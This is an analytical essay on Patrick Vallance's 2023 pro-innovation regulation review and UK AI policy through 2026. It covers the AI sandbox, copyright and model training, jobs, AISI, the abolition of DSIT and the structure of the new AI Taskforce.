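Vallance (2023), in *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*, found that more than ten regulators had digital technology in their remit and that their demands overlapped or conflicted. A company launching a satellite, for example, needed licences from the aviation and communications regulators and sometimes a third to export its equipment. Regulators also struggled to hire AI specialists, who could earn more elsewhere. They had little to gain from approving new products, because people notice when a regulator approves a harmful product but rarely notice when it blocks a good one.

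The fourth problem was when to regulate. Technology often moves faster than regulators, but Vallance reported that industry saw a greater risk in regulating too early than too late. He recommended that the government avoid regulating new digital technologies early, and meanwhile learn enough to write good rules later.

This is the least convincing part of the review. Companies bear the cost of early rules, but much of the harm from late rules falls on other people, so industry's opinion cannot settle which risk is greater. Vallance had also consulted regulators and academics, but on this point he relied on what companies told him. The advice also seems at odds with his main lesson from the pandemic, to act before the evidence is complete. The two can be reconciled if AI's harms grow slowly enough for a government to see them coming, but he did not argue that they do.

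Vallance proposed regulating new technologies in three stages. The UK would first keep its rules flexible and be willing to differ from other countries, then learn from supervised experiments, and finally agree common standards with other countries so that British companies could sell abroad. He thought this was urgent for AI because companies had told him that the UK had 12 to 24 months to become one of the best places to build firms that make large general-purpose models.

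#### The sandbox

His first recommendation was a regulatory sandbox for AI, run by several regulators together and open within six months. It would work roughly like this:

1. Companies apply by a deadline, under published criteria, with products that address a social problem or a field in which the UK could lead.
2. Those accepted test their product on real customers for a limited time. Regulators supervise them closely but relax some rules, and the companies face no risk of fines or liability.
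3. At the end, the regulators make a joint decision on any licence or rule the product needs.
4. The regulators publish what they learned and use it to improve the rules for everyone.

Vallance wanted the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum to organise it. The forum brings together the regulators for communications, data protection, competition and finance. Suggestions for the first trials included generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and medical devices that use AI.

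The joint decision was the best feature of the design, because approval from one regulator is worth little to a company if another then refuses. The protection from liability is harder to defend, because it moves some of the risk from the company to the customers trying out its product. Vallance asked for consumer safeguards but did not specify who would compensate harmed customers.

#### What the government accepted

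In its response, HM Government (2023) accepted all the recommendations. Several of the commitments were nonetheless weaker than what Vallance had asked for.

| Vallance's recommendation | The government's commitment in March 2023 |
|---|---|
| An AI sandbox in operation within six months | Immediate talks with regulators, but no opening date |
| A clear policy on copyright and generative AI | A code of practice by the summer |
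| Easier access to public data for companies | A catalogue for officials by 2025, and a study of opening it to industry |
| Clearer data protection guidance for firms that sell AI as a service | Agreement in principle, with the decision left to the regulator |
| Time in Parliament that autumn for a law covering self-driving vehicles | Legislation "when parliamentary time allows" |

The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, welcomed the review's focus on AI and noted that it already ran its own sandbox (ICO (2023)).

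By May the government expected the new sandbox to take six to twelve months. Vallance discussed the delay at a farewell hearing on 3 May (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He thought that "the quicker you do these things, the better", and that some regulators had already made a good start between themselves. He admitted that "it is much easier to write a review than to implement the solution" when discussing the rules for satellite launches, which were also late.

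His successor, Angela McLean, took over the wider review. By November 2023 it had also covered green industries, life sciences and the creative industries, according to HM Government's (2023) reply to her final recommendations. The law on self-driving vehicles passed in May 2024.

The sandbox took much longer. In April 2024 the forum's four regulators opened a joint advice service for companies, but it could explain the rules, not relax them. Individual regulators ran their own schemes. The Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox for AI received a record number of applications for its second round, so the demand Vallance had reported was real.

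DSIT later revived the idea of a sandbox across regulators under the name AI Growth Lab. Emran Mian, the department's most senior official, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in March 2026 that the department had openly asked AI companies which regulations were getting in their way. Reeves launched an advisory version, in which regulators explain how existing rules apply to new uses of AI, on 9 June 2026 in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*. The advisory version started with legal services, where firms want to know how to keep clients' information confidential and how far they must be able to explain an AI system's output.

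She also promised a law, to come in the autumn, that would let companies test products that current rules prohibit. So 39 months after Vallance asked for a sandbox within six months, the government had started the advice but was still preparing the powers. A regulator usually cannot suspend an Act of Parliament itself, so a sandbox that relaxes the rules will often need legislation first. Vallance had noted that some of his proposals might need new laws, so his six-month deadline seems to have been unrealistic from the start. But three years later, a government under a different Prime Minister and party was still pursuing the idea.

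### An AI law or existing regulators

In May 2023, when he held no government post, Vallance gave his clearest view on what to regulate in AI. He told MPs that he "would not regulate the advance of the technology" but would think very carefully about how people apply it. When Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP, asked whether he meant regulating outcomes, he said yes.

Regulating AI sector by sector lets regulators use the expertise they already have. The same language model can draft a marketing email or suggest a diagnosis, and only the diagnosis needs a medical regulator's attention. This approach works less well for dangers that come from the model itself. If a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, that ability exists before anyone has built a product with it, and no sector's regulator is clearly responsible. A handful of developers is also easier to supervise than millions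 of users.

Labour's 2024 manifesto went further than Vallance had, promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. After Labour won the election, he became a minister. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's programme, also mentioned legislation on such models. Ministers continued to say, however, that existing regulators should deal with most uses of AI.

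The promised law had still not appeared when Vallance, Kendall and Mian gave evidence to the Lords committee on 3 March 2026. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a former minister in the same department, asked whether the government would act case by case instead of creating an overall legal duty. "Yes," said Kendall, then responsible for the policy, and her examples all concerned particular harms. She said she planned to close a gap in the law on illegal content from AI chatbots, and that the communications regulator could fine the company behind the chatbot Grok, or have the service blocked, if it broke British law.

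That is much closer to what Vallance recommended in 2023 than to the manifesto. Crediting or blaming him for it would be a mistake, because Kendall outranked him and he did not speak about AI legislation at the hearing. When Lord Stern asked how the government could steer AI towards its most valuable uses, Vallance, who was also an energy minister, mentioned only a new study of AI in the energy system. Lucy Yu was leading the study, which was to cover the whole system and report that summer.

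### Copyright

Vallance's review caused the government the most difficulty on copyright, because he recommended something ministers had just begun to abandon.

To train a generative model, developers normally have to copy huge collections of text, images or music. Since 2014, UK law has allowed text and data mining without the copyright owner's permission, but only for non-commercial research. In 2022 the government proposed to allow it for any purpose, including commercial training. Creative industries objected strongly, and the government said it would reconsider after a critical report from a Lords committee, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Pro-innovation regulation of digital technologies* (2023).

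A few weeks later, still as GCSA, Vallance urged the government to find ways to allow mining "for any purpose", including mining of publicly available copyrighted work. He based this on a distinction between a model's inputs and outputs. Under his proposal, developers could train on a novel, but its author could still sue if the model reproduced a substantial part of it.

To protect creators, he also wanted a code of practice, labels on images that AI had generated or altered, and technical ways to give credit, such as watermarks. He said the Intellectual Property Office, which runs copyright policy, should give AI companies clearer guidance on the law, gather information on systematic infringement and encourage tools that help copyright owners find it.

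The government again accepted the recommendation but changed its substance. Vallance had emphasised freeing the inputs, whereas the government proposed that companies and copyright owners negotiate over them. Under its code, a company that signed up could expect owners to offer it a "reasonable licence" (permission to use their work, usually in return for payment). The government said it might legislate if the two sides failed to agree.

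#### The two sides

AI developers argue that a model learns general patterns from a work and does not usually store a copy to sell. Under a strict British rule, they would have to find and pay the owners of millions of works, many of whom are unknown, and only the largest companies could afford to try. Developers can also train their models abroad and then offer them in Britain, so the rule might drive away investment without stopping anyone from using British work. Vallance made a version of this argument when he warned that restricting training data would probably put the UK at a disadvantage.

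Artists, musicians and publishers reply that copyright exists to prevent people from copying a whole work without permission, and that the difficulty of paying many rights holders does not entitle AI companies to use their work for free. They also dispute that protecting the output is enough. An illustrator can lose commissions to a model trained on her pictures if it produces cheap images in a similar style, even if none of them is close enough to any one picture for her to win in court. Owners also cannot enforce their rights or sell licences if companies do not disclose which works they used.

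Vallance's distinction does not fully answer the second argument, because the economic harm can happen without any infringing output. The developers have the better case on practicality, at least for the many works whose owners nobody can trace. How much the UK would gain from a broad exception depends on whether companies would train large models here if the law allowed it. Vallance told MPs two months later that new models were "going to come from big companies", and those companies consider cheap electricity and enough computing power as well as copyright when they choose where to build.

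At that hearing, in May, he sounded less certain about the law. He compared an AI model to a painter who has seen many pictures, which inevitably influence the painter's work without making it a copy. He then said the challenge was to decide where acceptable influence ends and copying begins. He had proposed an answer to that question in March. But the change was mostly in tone, because he still thought that too much regulation of training data would "probably just stifle innovation".

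Training a model is only partly like a painter learning from other people's work. A person who learns from books and pictures has usually bought, borrowed or paid to see at least some of them, and can produce only a limited amount in a lifetime. A company can copy millions of works to train one model and then sell its output to many customers at once.

Vallance hoped that technology would eventually let people trace which data had gone into a model, but accepted that it could not yet do so. Tracing would settle many arguments over who should receive any payment, but not whether they deserve it.

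#### From failed talks to the Lords

The Intellectual Property Office brought AI companies and copyright owners together to write the code, but they could not agree. In February 2024 Rishi Sunak's government admitted that the talks would not produce an effective voluntary code. The threat of legislation had not forced a deal, perhaps because each side hoped a new law would favour it.

Vallance was a minister when the Labour government tried again. In December 2024 it consulted on allowing commercial AI training on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, and on rules to make AI companies more open about their data. The proposal was more generous to developers than the failed code and close to what Vallance had recommended, but it added the opt-out to protect owners. Many creators said they would have to protect property that was already theirs, with no reliable technical means of doing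 so.

The dispute then moved to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mainly about other uses of data. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer and film director, led an attempt to make AI companies disclose the copyrighted works they had used. The Lords voted for versions of this requirement several times in 2025, and the government used its Commons majority to remove them. Ministers argued that they should finish the consultation before changing one part of the law. Kidron's supporters replied that companies were copying works in the meantime, and that existing rights were of little use to owners who could not see the copying.

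The Lords gave way in June 2025, and the bill became law without the duty to disclose. In return, Parliament required ministers to publish an assessment of the economic effects and a report on copyright and AI within nine months. Ministers also stopped describing the opt-out as their preferred choice.

By June 2026 the government was putting more effort into licensing. Reeves highlighted the Creative Content Exchange, a trial of ways to share material from national cultural institutions securely and "on clear commercial terms". Such a marketplace could make licences cheaper to arrange, which would answer one of the developers' main objections. But museums and archives are easier to start with than thousands of novelists and musicians who may not want to sell. Companies and creators still did not have a decision more than three years after Vallance called for a rapid one.

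### Jobs

Vallance told MPs in May 2023 that AI's effect on jobs "could be as big as the industrial revolution was". The Independent, in *AI could affect jobs as much as the industrial revolution*, reported the remark alongside the news that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, had left Google. Vallance's overall message was more hopeful than the headline. He said the starting point should be that AI is useful, citing better medical imaging and easier legal work.

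He also used the Industrial Revolution to suggest how the change might unfold. In his account, economic output fell at first, while people moved between jobs, and the benefits came later. Economic historians, however, generally say that British output kept growing, if slowly, while many workers' wages hardly rose for decades.

A government could respond if output fell first, because the fall would show in its economic statistics. But if wages stagnate while the economy grows, the figures ministers watch most closely may look healthy for years, and the people who lose their work may never share in the gains.

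Vallance wanted the government to work out in advance which jobs and sectors AI would affect most and plan how to retrain people. He thought AI could do the routine work in some jobs, leaving more time for what only people can do. His example was a doctor having more time with a patient.

That is possible, but it depends on how organisations use the time AI saves. A health service that saves an hour of a doctor's time can offer longer appointments, see more patients or employ fewer doctors. Vallance acknowledged that AI could also leave many people without a job, but he did not estimate how many or how soon.

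The questions about jobs at the March 2026 hearing went to Kendall, and Vallance did not add to her answers. She told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that AI would create some jobs and destroy others, and that the government would not leave people to cope alone. The government planned to train 10 million people in AI skills by 2030 and had reached one million. A new AI and the Future of Work Unit, with representatives from business and the trade unions, would study the effects and coordinate a response. Baroness Jones asked what would make it more useful than other government units, and whether it would do anything besides research. Mian said the department was still expanding the team.

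In June, Reeves announced another body, the AI Economics Institute, to be chaired by the Nobel Prize-winning economist Simon Johnson. AI companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to give it data on how people use their products. Both bodies were meant to provide the kind of analysis that Vallance had called for three years earlier. Good evidence on jobs takes time to collect, and some workers will get help too late if retraining is delayed until it is available.

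### Risk, testing and a pause

Vallance told Fletcher that the speed of AI had surprised everyone, and that large models were doing things even people close to the field had not been sure they would do. He listed three areas of concern. The most immediate, he thought, was truth, because AI can produce convincing imitations of almost anything. The others were jobs and what happens when models "start to do things that you really did not expect".

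For the first problem, he suggested labelling AI output where appropriate, so that nobody mistakes it for something else. Labels help with honest users, but someone who wants to deceive people will try to remove the label or use a model that does not add one.

He was more cautious about unexpected behaviour. He said it might be a longer-term question, that people disagreed about how far it could go, and that the MPs should find out which assumptions were behind the disagreement. He had worked this way as GCSA, and the advice is useful because two experts can accept the same test results and still differ on whether future models will be controllable. But he did not tell the committee how likely he thought people were to lose control of an advanced system, or what the government should do if experts continued to disagree.

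Vallance was also asked about a proposed pause in AI training. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks, had published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, suggested that a pause would be wrong because China and other countries would carry on. Vallance replied that "unilaterally falling behind" did not seem very sensible.

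His answer is about a pause by Britain alone. The letter had called for a pause that included every major developer and that outsiders could verify, which would be much harder to achieve. A few minutes earlier, Vallance had told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that no country could protect itself from harmful AI on its own and that there needed to be an international position. His answers rule out a pause by Britain alone but leave open whether he would support one that other countries joined.

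Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked Vallance whether the UK needed its own AI capability, given that foreign companies dominated the field. Vallance thought trying to build a better large language model than theirs would be a poor use of public money, and compared the idea to inventing a new internet. He added that he might be wrong, and that DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to Google's parent company, might manage it.

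Vallance argued that the country needed the ability to use other people's models, probe them and find their weaknesses. The government had already announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models in April 2023, and the taskforce later became AISI. His evidence supported this policy but came too late to have been its source.

At the 2026 hearing it was again Kendall and Mian who spoke about AISI. Kendall praised its staff and its work with companies to identify risks. Mian said it tested models before and after release, that developers had strengthened their safeguards in response, and that its latest report had found rapid improvement in models' ability to carry out cyber tasks. Baroness Jones asked what AISI could do to stop a really dangerous model from spreading. Mian pointed to the companies' cooperation, which had worked well so far, and to existing regulation, which the government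 would strengthen where necessary.

That does not settle the hardest case, where AISI finds a serious danger and the developer wants to release the model anyway. Vallance's 2023 position has the same gap. He wanted the state to be able to understand the most advanced models but not to regulate their development, so it could learn that a model was dangerous and still have to rely on the company not to release it.

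## July 2026: resignation, the end of DSIT and the new post

Vallance's two years as a minister ended on Monday 20 July 2026, the day Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister. Burnham closed Vallance's department the same day. By the end of the week Vallance was working for the new government as chair of the AI Taskforce.

### The week

On Friday 17 July the Financial Times reported that Burnham planned to abolish DSIT and move technology policy into a larger business department, according to ITPro's *UK tech trade associations hit out amidst reports DSIT could be scrapped*. Greenberg's *Will Andy Burnham Scrap DSIT?* quotes a senior Labour source who told the newspaper that DSIT's work "needs to be mainstreamed" and that the department "has not been firing on all cylinders". Under the reported plan, the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, rather than a minister, would oversee AI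 in the public sector.

In an open letter that weekend, the industry groups techUK and the Startup Coalition asked Burnham to drop the idea, which they called "the wrong change at the wrong time". He took office on the Monday and went ahead with it.

Vallance announced that he was resigning for "personal reasons" after nearly a decade in government, and said he would go on helping Burnham's team "in a non-ministerial capacity", according to Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance and Liz Kendall leave DSIT roles in reshuffle* (2026). Kendall, his Secretary of State, left the same day. Downing Street then confirmed that DSIT would close and merge with the business department, Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026) reported. Kanishka Narayan stayed as AI minister and gained the right to attend Cabinet.

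On Tuesday 21 July Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the House of Lords, set out the changes in a written statement. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had an urgent question that day on what DSIT's abolition meant for AISI, the Sovereign AI Fund, the Government Digital Service and UKRI (Lords Whips, *Oral Questions*, 2026). Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent told peers where each body would go and said that UKRI's £9.22 billion budget would continue.

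Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, warned that a reorganisation like this takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier AI models. Another peer, Mike Dixon, estimated that British spending on AI was about 0.3% of the £500 billion the leading companies would spend that year, or roughly £1.5 billion. He asked whether the government would now concentrate on the areas where the UK had an advantage. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, Anderson replied that economic growth was a priority, which did not answer his question.

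The government published a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, on the Wednesday. It mentioned a new AI Taskforce and "a Prime Ministerial adviser on AI", but named no one. On Friday 24 July the Cabinet Office announced that Vallance would chair the Taskforce and the Oxford-Cambridge Growth Corridor.

### Why he left and came back

Vallance did not explain his personal reasons for resigning, and there is no good basis for guessing them. He resigned before DSIT was abolished but three days after the Financial Times story about the plan for the department, so the plan could have influenced his decision. Research Plus, a group of universities, linked the two in its *Statement on HM Government Changes* (2026), but mistakenly described him as standing down "following the abolition" of DSIT.

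Any objection Vallance had to DSIT's closure did not stop him working for the Prime Minister who ordered it. When he accepted the new post, he said the government was sending a signal "clearer than ever before" about its commitment to AI and science. He may still have preferred to keep the department, or have seen the merger as a convenient time to leave.

The idea that Burnham wanted him out is also conjecture. The government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists Vallance among 35 people who "left government", but does not separate those who resigned from those Burnham sacked, such as the business secretary, Peter Kyle. The job offer makes it unlikely that Vallance was sacked.

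The most likely explanation for his quick return is that he and Burnham's team had at least discussed an advisory role before he resigned. His promise to keep helping them supports this. The fact sheet's reference to an adviser may have been an early description of his job, though it could also have meant a separate post. The Cabinet Office did not say when Burnham made the offer.

Official records give different dates for his departure. UK Parliament's *Lord Vallance of Balham* lists both of his ministerial posts as ending on 20 July, while his government biography, *Lord Vallance*, gives 22 July. The government has not explained the later date, but it probably reflects the paperwork of the reshuffle. Ministers do not automatically lose their posts when the Prime Minister changes, and Burnham took several days to fill the junior jobs. Another official biography, *Alison McGovern MP*, lists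 her as leaving one post and starting the next on 22 July, and officials may have recorded Vallance's departure in the same batch.

The dates for his successor are also inconsistent. The government's page on *Chris McDonald MP* dates his appointment as Minister for Science, Innovation and Investment in the new department to 21 July. Three days later, Labour had announced that McDonald would get the science job, but officials were still saying that nothing had been decided, according to Times Higher Education's *McDonald seen as likely science minister amid reshuffle confusion* (2026). For Vallance's departure, 20 July is the better date, since he announced his resignation that day and Parliament's record gives the same date.

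#### Reactions

Scientists and companies reacted mostly to Vallance's departure. Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, said in the society's *Changes to government science department* that he was very sorry to see him go and called him "an outstanding voice for science in Government". Richard Torbett, who heads the drug industry's trade association, credited him with starting to improve how companies abroad saw the UK. John Hardy, a neuroscientist at UCL, had found it reassuring that someone who understood science and medicine "had the ear of the PM".

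Vallance regained that access to the Prime Minister on 24 July, but he did not return to the job for which most of these people had praised him. McDonald, a chemical engineer who had spent 20 years in the steel industry, became the minister responsible for research and UKRI. Research Plus published its regrets on the day Vallance returned, and they still largely applied because universities had lost him as their minister.

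Praise for the appointment came mainly from people who made it or would work with Vallance. Burnham cited Vallance's "track record of delivery", and Narayan praised his mix of scientific expertise and government experience. Computer Weekly's *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* called his return a sign of "a rethink on AI". It also repeated the Cabinet Office's overstatement of his role in the Vaccine Taskforce.

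### Where DSIT's work went

The government divided the department's work between three places. The table combines the fact sheet, Anderson's answers and McDonald's list of responsibilities.

| New home | Cabinet minister | Main work taken from DSIT |
|---|---|---|
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST) | Jonathan Reynolds | Science and innovation policy, UKRI, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the Sovereign AI Unit, the Intellectual Property Office |
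| Cabinet Office and OPMC | Louise Haigh | AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector, AISI |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Lisa Nandy | Government Digital Service, telecoms, online safety, disinformation |

The Government Digital Service builds and runs online public services. Dunlop points out in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that it includes the Incubator for AI, which develops AI tools for government. So the Cabinet Office became responsible for getting the public sector to use AI, while one of the main teams that could build the tools went to the culture department. The copyright dispute is also split between departments, because the Intellectual Property Office is in DBIST and Nandy is responsible for the creative industries.

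Much of this restored older arrangements. In 2024 Starmer's government had moved the Government Digital Service and the Incubator for AI from the Cabinet Office to DSIT. According to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department*, people familiar with the discussions said the decision to break up DSIT began in the Cabinet Office. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, said officials at the centre of government had "always been a bit annoyed" about losing those teams. Neither Downing Street nor DSIT would comment.

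This account is plausible, but it rests on unnamed sources and a former adviser who opposed the closure. It also only partly fits the result, because the Cabinet Office gained AI strategy and AISI but did not get the Government Digital Service back, which is odd if the main aim was to recover lost responsibilities.

### The dispute over the break-up

#### Lost time

Everyone expected the reorganisation to cause delays, and they disagreed mainly about whether the result would justify them. Matt Clifford, who had advised both Starmer and Rishi Sunak on AI, called the plan "a big mistake" because it would tie up senior technology officials at a critical moment. Ian Hogarth, the chair of AISI, said changes like this "basically distract departments for a year" and that DSIT was one of the departments "visibly delivering". Both comments appeared in Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition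 criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026). Clifford and Hogarth knew the work well, but they had also helped to set up the arrangements Burnham was about to break up.

Dunlop, who works at the Institute for Government, had less of a personal stake and reached the same conclusion. She said a merger could cost hundreds of millions of pounds, because it requires new IT systems, matching the salaries of staff from different departments and a period of lower productivity. She argued that DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up, and that Burnham could have given it more support if he thought it was ineffective. John Redwood, a former Conservative minister who favours abolishing departments, gave only "one cheer" in *The abolition of a department* (Redwood, 2026), because he doubted that the government would end up any smaller.

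Some of these warnings proved right in the first weeks. On 4 August the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was still asking three secretaries of state where DSIT's teams would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026). Two weeks of confusion is much less than a lost year, though. The damage probably varied, because UKRI and AISI could carry on with their own staff under a new department, whereas policy teams had to work out who their minister was.

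#### Science inside a business department

Ministers argued that science should not be separated from the industries that use it. Reynolds said that combining research and business would help turn British discoveries into products, and promised that science would not be "a secondary issue". He had already written the industrial strategy that guides much of UKRI's spending.

Some former science ministers agreed with him. Greg Clark, who had run an earlier department that combined business and science, said government had "too many silos". George Freeman, a Conservative who had served at DSIT, thought it had neglected other technologies and become "an AI deep-tech department focused on Google". Diana Beech, a former DSIT adviser, thought researchers had grown used to dealing with people who already valued science and would now have to show what it did for the economy. Their comments, all made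 after the closure, appear in Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026).

Others worried mainly that research with no quick return would lose out. Vivienne Stern, chief executive of Universities UK, expected "immense pressure to move more of the budget towards today's priorities". Adam Tickell, vice-chancellor of the University of Birmingham, feared that research would become "a small cog" in a large department. Nurse did not oppose the merger, but said science must be "in no way a junior partner".

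DSIT spent about £14 billion a year, compared with about £4 billion at the old business department. Andy Westwood, a professor at Manchester and former ministerial adviser, noted that the merger would therefore expand the resources available for industrial strategy. That is attractive to a business secretary, but it is also what Stern feared, because a large research budget is safer when the minister in charge has few other things to spend it on.

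Vallance's separate budget for curiosity-driven research offers some protection, but only while ministers respect the division. CaSE's *What does the new Government mean for R&D?* (2026) pointed out that no Cabinet minister now has science and technology as a sole responsibility. Beech countered that research had gained two ministers to speak for it in Cabinet, Reynolds and Narayan. But Reynolds also has to represent trade, steel and workers' rights, and Narayan is responsible for AI.

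University leaders soon became less critical. The Russell Group of research universities welcomed the merger on the day of the announcement, and within days Tickell was "enthusiastic about the future". Times Higher Education's *Editor’s note* (2026) attributes this partly to universities deferring to the people who now funded them, and partly to a real argument that a bigger department would have more influence in Cabinet. The change in tone is therefore weak evidence that the original fears were wrong.

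#### AI at the centre

Moving AI closer to the Prime Minister had wider support, even among people who disliked the rest of the plan. Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, argued that AI affects every department, from health to defence, and that only the centre of government can make the biggest trade-offs. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, thought it sensible to spread responsibility across departments and coordinate it in Cabinet, though he said success would depend on execution. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to closure of DSIT* quoted both. Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition still called the abolition "clearly a bad thing", but said that if anyone in Cabinet could make up for it, Narayan could.

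Johnson objected that DSIT had kept the people working on AI research, supply chains and regulation "under the same roof", and that one minister could not replace that. Dunlop added that being in the Cabinet Office had not much helped the Government Digital Service, which had struggled to modernise other departments from there.

Torr and Johnson were describing different problems. A minister close to the Prime Minister can settle a dispute between the health department and the Treasury more easily than DSIT could. But officials who used to settle smaller questions within one department now have to agree them across three. Narayan has posts in two of those but no formal role in the third, the culture department, which runs the Government Digital Service.

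## How the Taskforce is built and what its chair can do

Journalists have named three different people as the head of the Taskforce. The Stack named Vallance in its headline, *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI taskforce*. Computer Weekly described the unit as "headed by" Narayan, and Civil Service World reported that Ilott would lead it. Narayan has the best claim, because the Cabinet Office said he "will lead" the Taskforce when announcing it. The confusion is understandable because each of them holds a different kind of authority.

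### Who reports to whom

| Person | Post | Part in the Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick Vallance | Chair | Reports directly to the Prime Minister |
| Kanishka Narayan | AI minister in the Cabinet Office and DBIST | Leads the Taskforce, which reports to him |
| Antonia Romeo | Cabinet Secretary and head of the OPMC | The Taskforce also reports to her |
| Ollie Ilott | Director general | Runs the Taskforce as an official |
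| Louise Haigh | First Secretary of State | Gives political leadership to the OPMC, where the Taskforce is based |

The chair's reporting line is separate from the unit's. Vallance can take a problem to Burnham without going through Narayan or Romeo, but the government has published nothing that gives him the power to direct Ilott's staff.

Romeo's and Haigh's roles come from the design of the OPMC. Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, traced the office to a 2024 recommendation by an Institute for Government commission. Hannah White, the institute's chief executive, called the office "long overdue" and thought it would help Burnham carry out his priorities. Her colleague Dunlop opposed closing DSIT, the technology department, so the institute's support for a stronger centre did not extend to breaking up that department.

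Ilott had already done much of this job at DSIT. According to his government biography, *Ollie Ilott*, he was a founding director of AISI and became the department's interim director general for AI in August 2025. He had also led the domestic team in the Prime Minister's private office and the strategy team of the Cabinet Office's Covid taskforce. He therefore knows how AISI tests models and how Downing Street settles disputes between departments. That should help a unit that has to persuade other departments to act.

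Narayan's position is weaker than his title suggests. He attends Cabinet but is not a full member. The government also abolished the post of Technology Secretary, as ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reported. The political monitoring company Dods Political Intelligence points out in its analysis *Kanishka Narayan* that more senior ministers control the spending in both of his departments.

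The Prime Minister also has an AI adviser, separate from Vallance, whose job is to support the Taskforce. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, held that post from August 2025 until the end of September 2026, when she became the Taskforce's security adviser.

### What it is for

The Taskforce has to direct the government's AI strategy, help the economy grow and get the public sector to use AI. Its position in the Cabinet Office suits the strategy and public sector work better than the work on growth.

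*The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, the official list of Narayan's responsibilities, shows that they are split between two departments. In the Cabinet Office he covers AI strategy, the Taskforce, AISI, public sector adoption and, with the Treasury, the AI Economics Institute. In DBIST he covers AI Growth Zones, computing for researchers, semiconductors, the Sovereign AI Unit and the use of AI by businesses. The problem is that most of what the government can do to help AI companies grow is therefore in DBIST, outside the Cabinet Office. Narayan can connect the two departments because he works in both, but Reynolds controls DBIST's budget.

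The list also puts "AI strategy" in the Cabinet Office and "AI policy" in DBIST without explaining the difference. Strategy presumably means the overall aims and policy the detailed measures, but that distinction will not always settle which department is responsible. A law on frontier AI, for example, could reasonably belong to either.

Dods Political Intelligence called the new structure "centralisation without consolidation". The government has moved decisions about AI closer to the Prime Minister but left many of the people and budgets needed to carry them out in other departments.

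### An imaginary decision

Suppose the Taskforce wants the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, to use an AI tool that summarises claimants' letters for its staff. This invented example combines the Taskforce's published structure with the usual rules for public spending, and the real process could differ.

Ilott's team could propose the tool, or DWP could ask for help with an idea of its own. Vallance might hear about a similar tool in industry and recommend it to both. The Incubator for AI could then build it, but officials in the culture department, which houses the Incubator, would have to agree to prioritise building the tool. DWP could also buy a tool from a company. Ward, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that public bodies mainly find AI expertise through a purchasing system run by the Crown Commercial Service, a central buying agency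 (Ward, 2026, *Public Sector*).

DWP would probably pay, because departments are still responsible for using AI in their own services. DWP's most senior official, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending, would have to be satisfied that the tool was good value. If that official objected, the Secretary of State could go ahead only by giving a written instruction, which the government would normally publish. The Treasury would also have to approve the contract if it was large enough.

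Several people could therefore stop the project. DWP's Secretary of State might fear that someone would lose their benefits because of a bad summary, and the Treasury might think the contract too expensive. Neither Vallance nor Narayan could overrule them. Vallance could ask Burnham to step in, and ministers usually give way to the Prime Minister, who can sack them. But Burnham has time for only a few such disputes, even with the Cabinet committee on AI that he announced in November. Most decisions about AI in public services are too small to reach him, so the Taskforce will usually have to persuade departments to agree.

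If the tool went wrong, DWP's Secretary of State would answer to the Commons for the harm to claimants, and Narayan would answer for the Taskforce. Senior officials would have to explain the spending to the Commons Public Accounts Committee. In January 2025 the committee questioned witnesses including Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, about AI in government.

Vallance would have no formal duty to explain anything. He is still a member of the House of Lords but no longer speaks for the government there. A Commons committee can invite him to give evidence but cannot compel him to attend, because he is a peer.

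### What the government has not published

The Cabinet Office announced the Taskforce without giving its budget, staff numbers, terms of reference or legal powers. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published these details elsewhere, or to have disclosed how long Vallance will serve or whether he is paid. In August, his official biography, *Lord Vallance*, did not mention the chairmanship.

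The government has announced large sums for related work. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reported that the October Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) listed a further £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one on responding to incidents that involve AI agents. Neither announcement included a share for the Taskforce. All this money is for safety and security, so it would not pay for the imaginary DWP tool.

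#### The chair's interests

Vallance's move out of government also changed what he has to disclose. The *List of Ministers' Interests* (2026) published in July covers everyone who was a minister on the 9th. He resigned eleven days later, so later editions will not include him unless he becomes a minister again. As a peer, he must still register his outside interests with the House of Lords. That register shows what a peer owns or earns, but not what the government has done to keep those interests separate from his official work.

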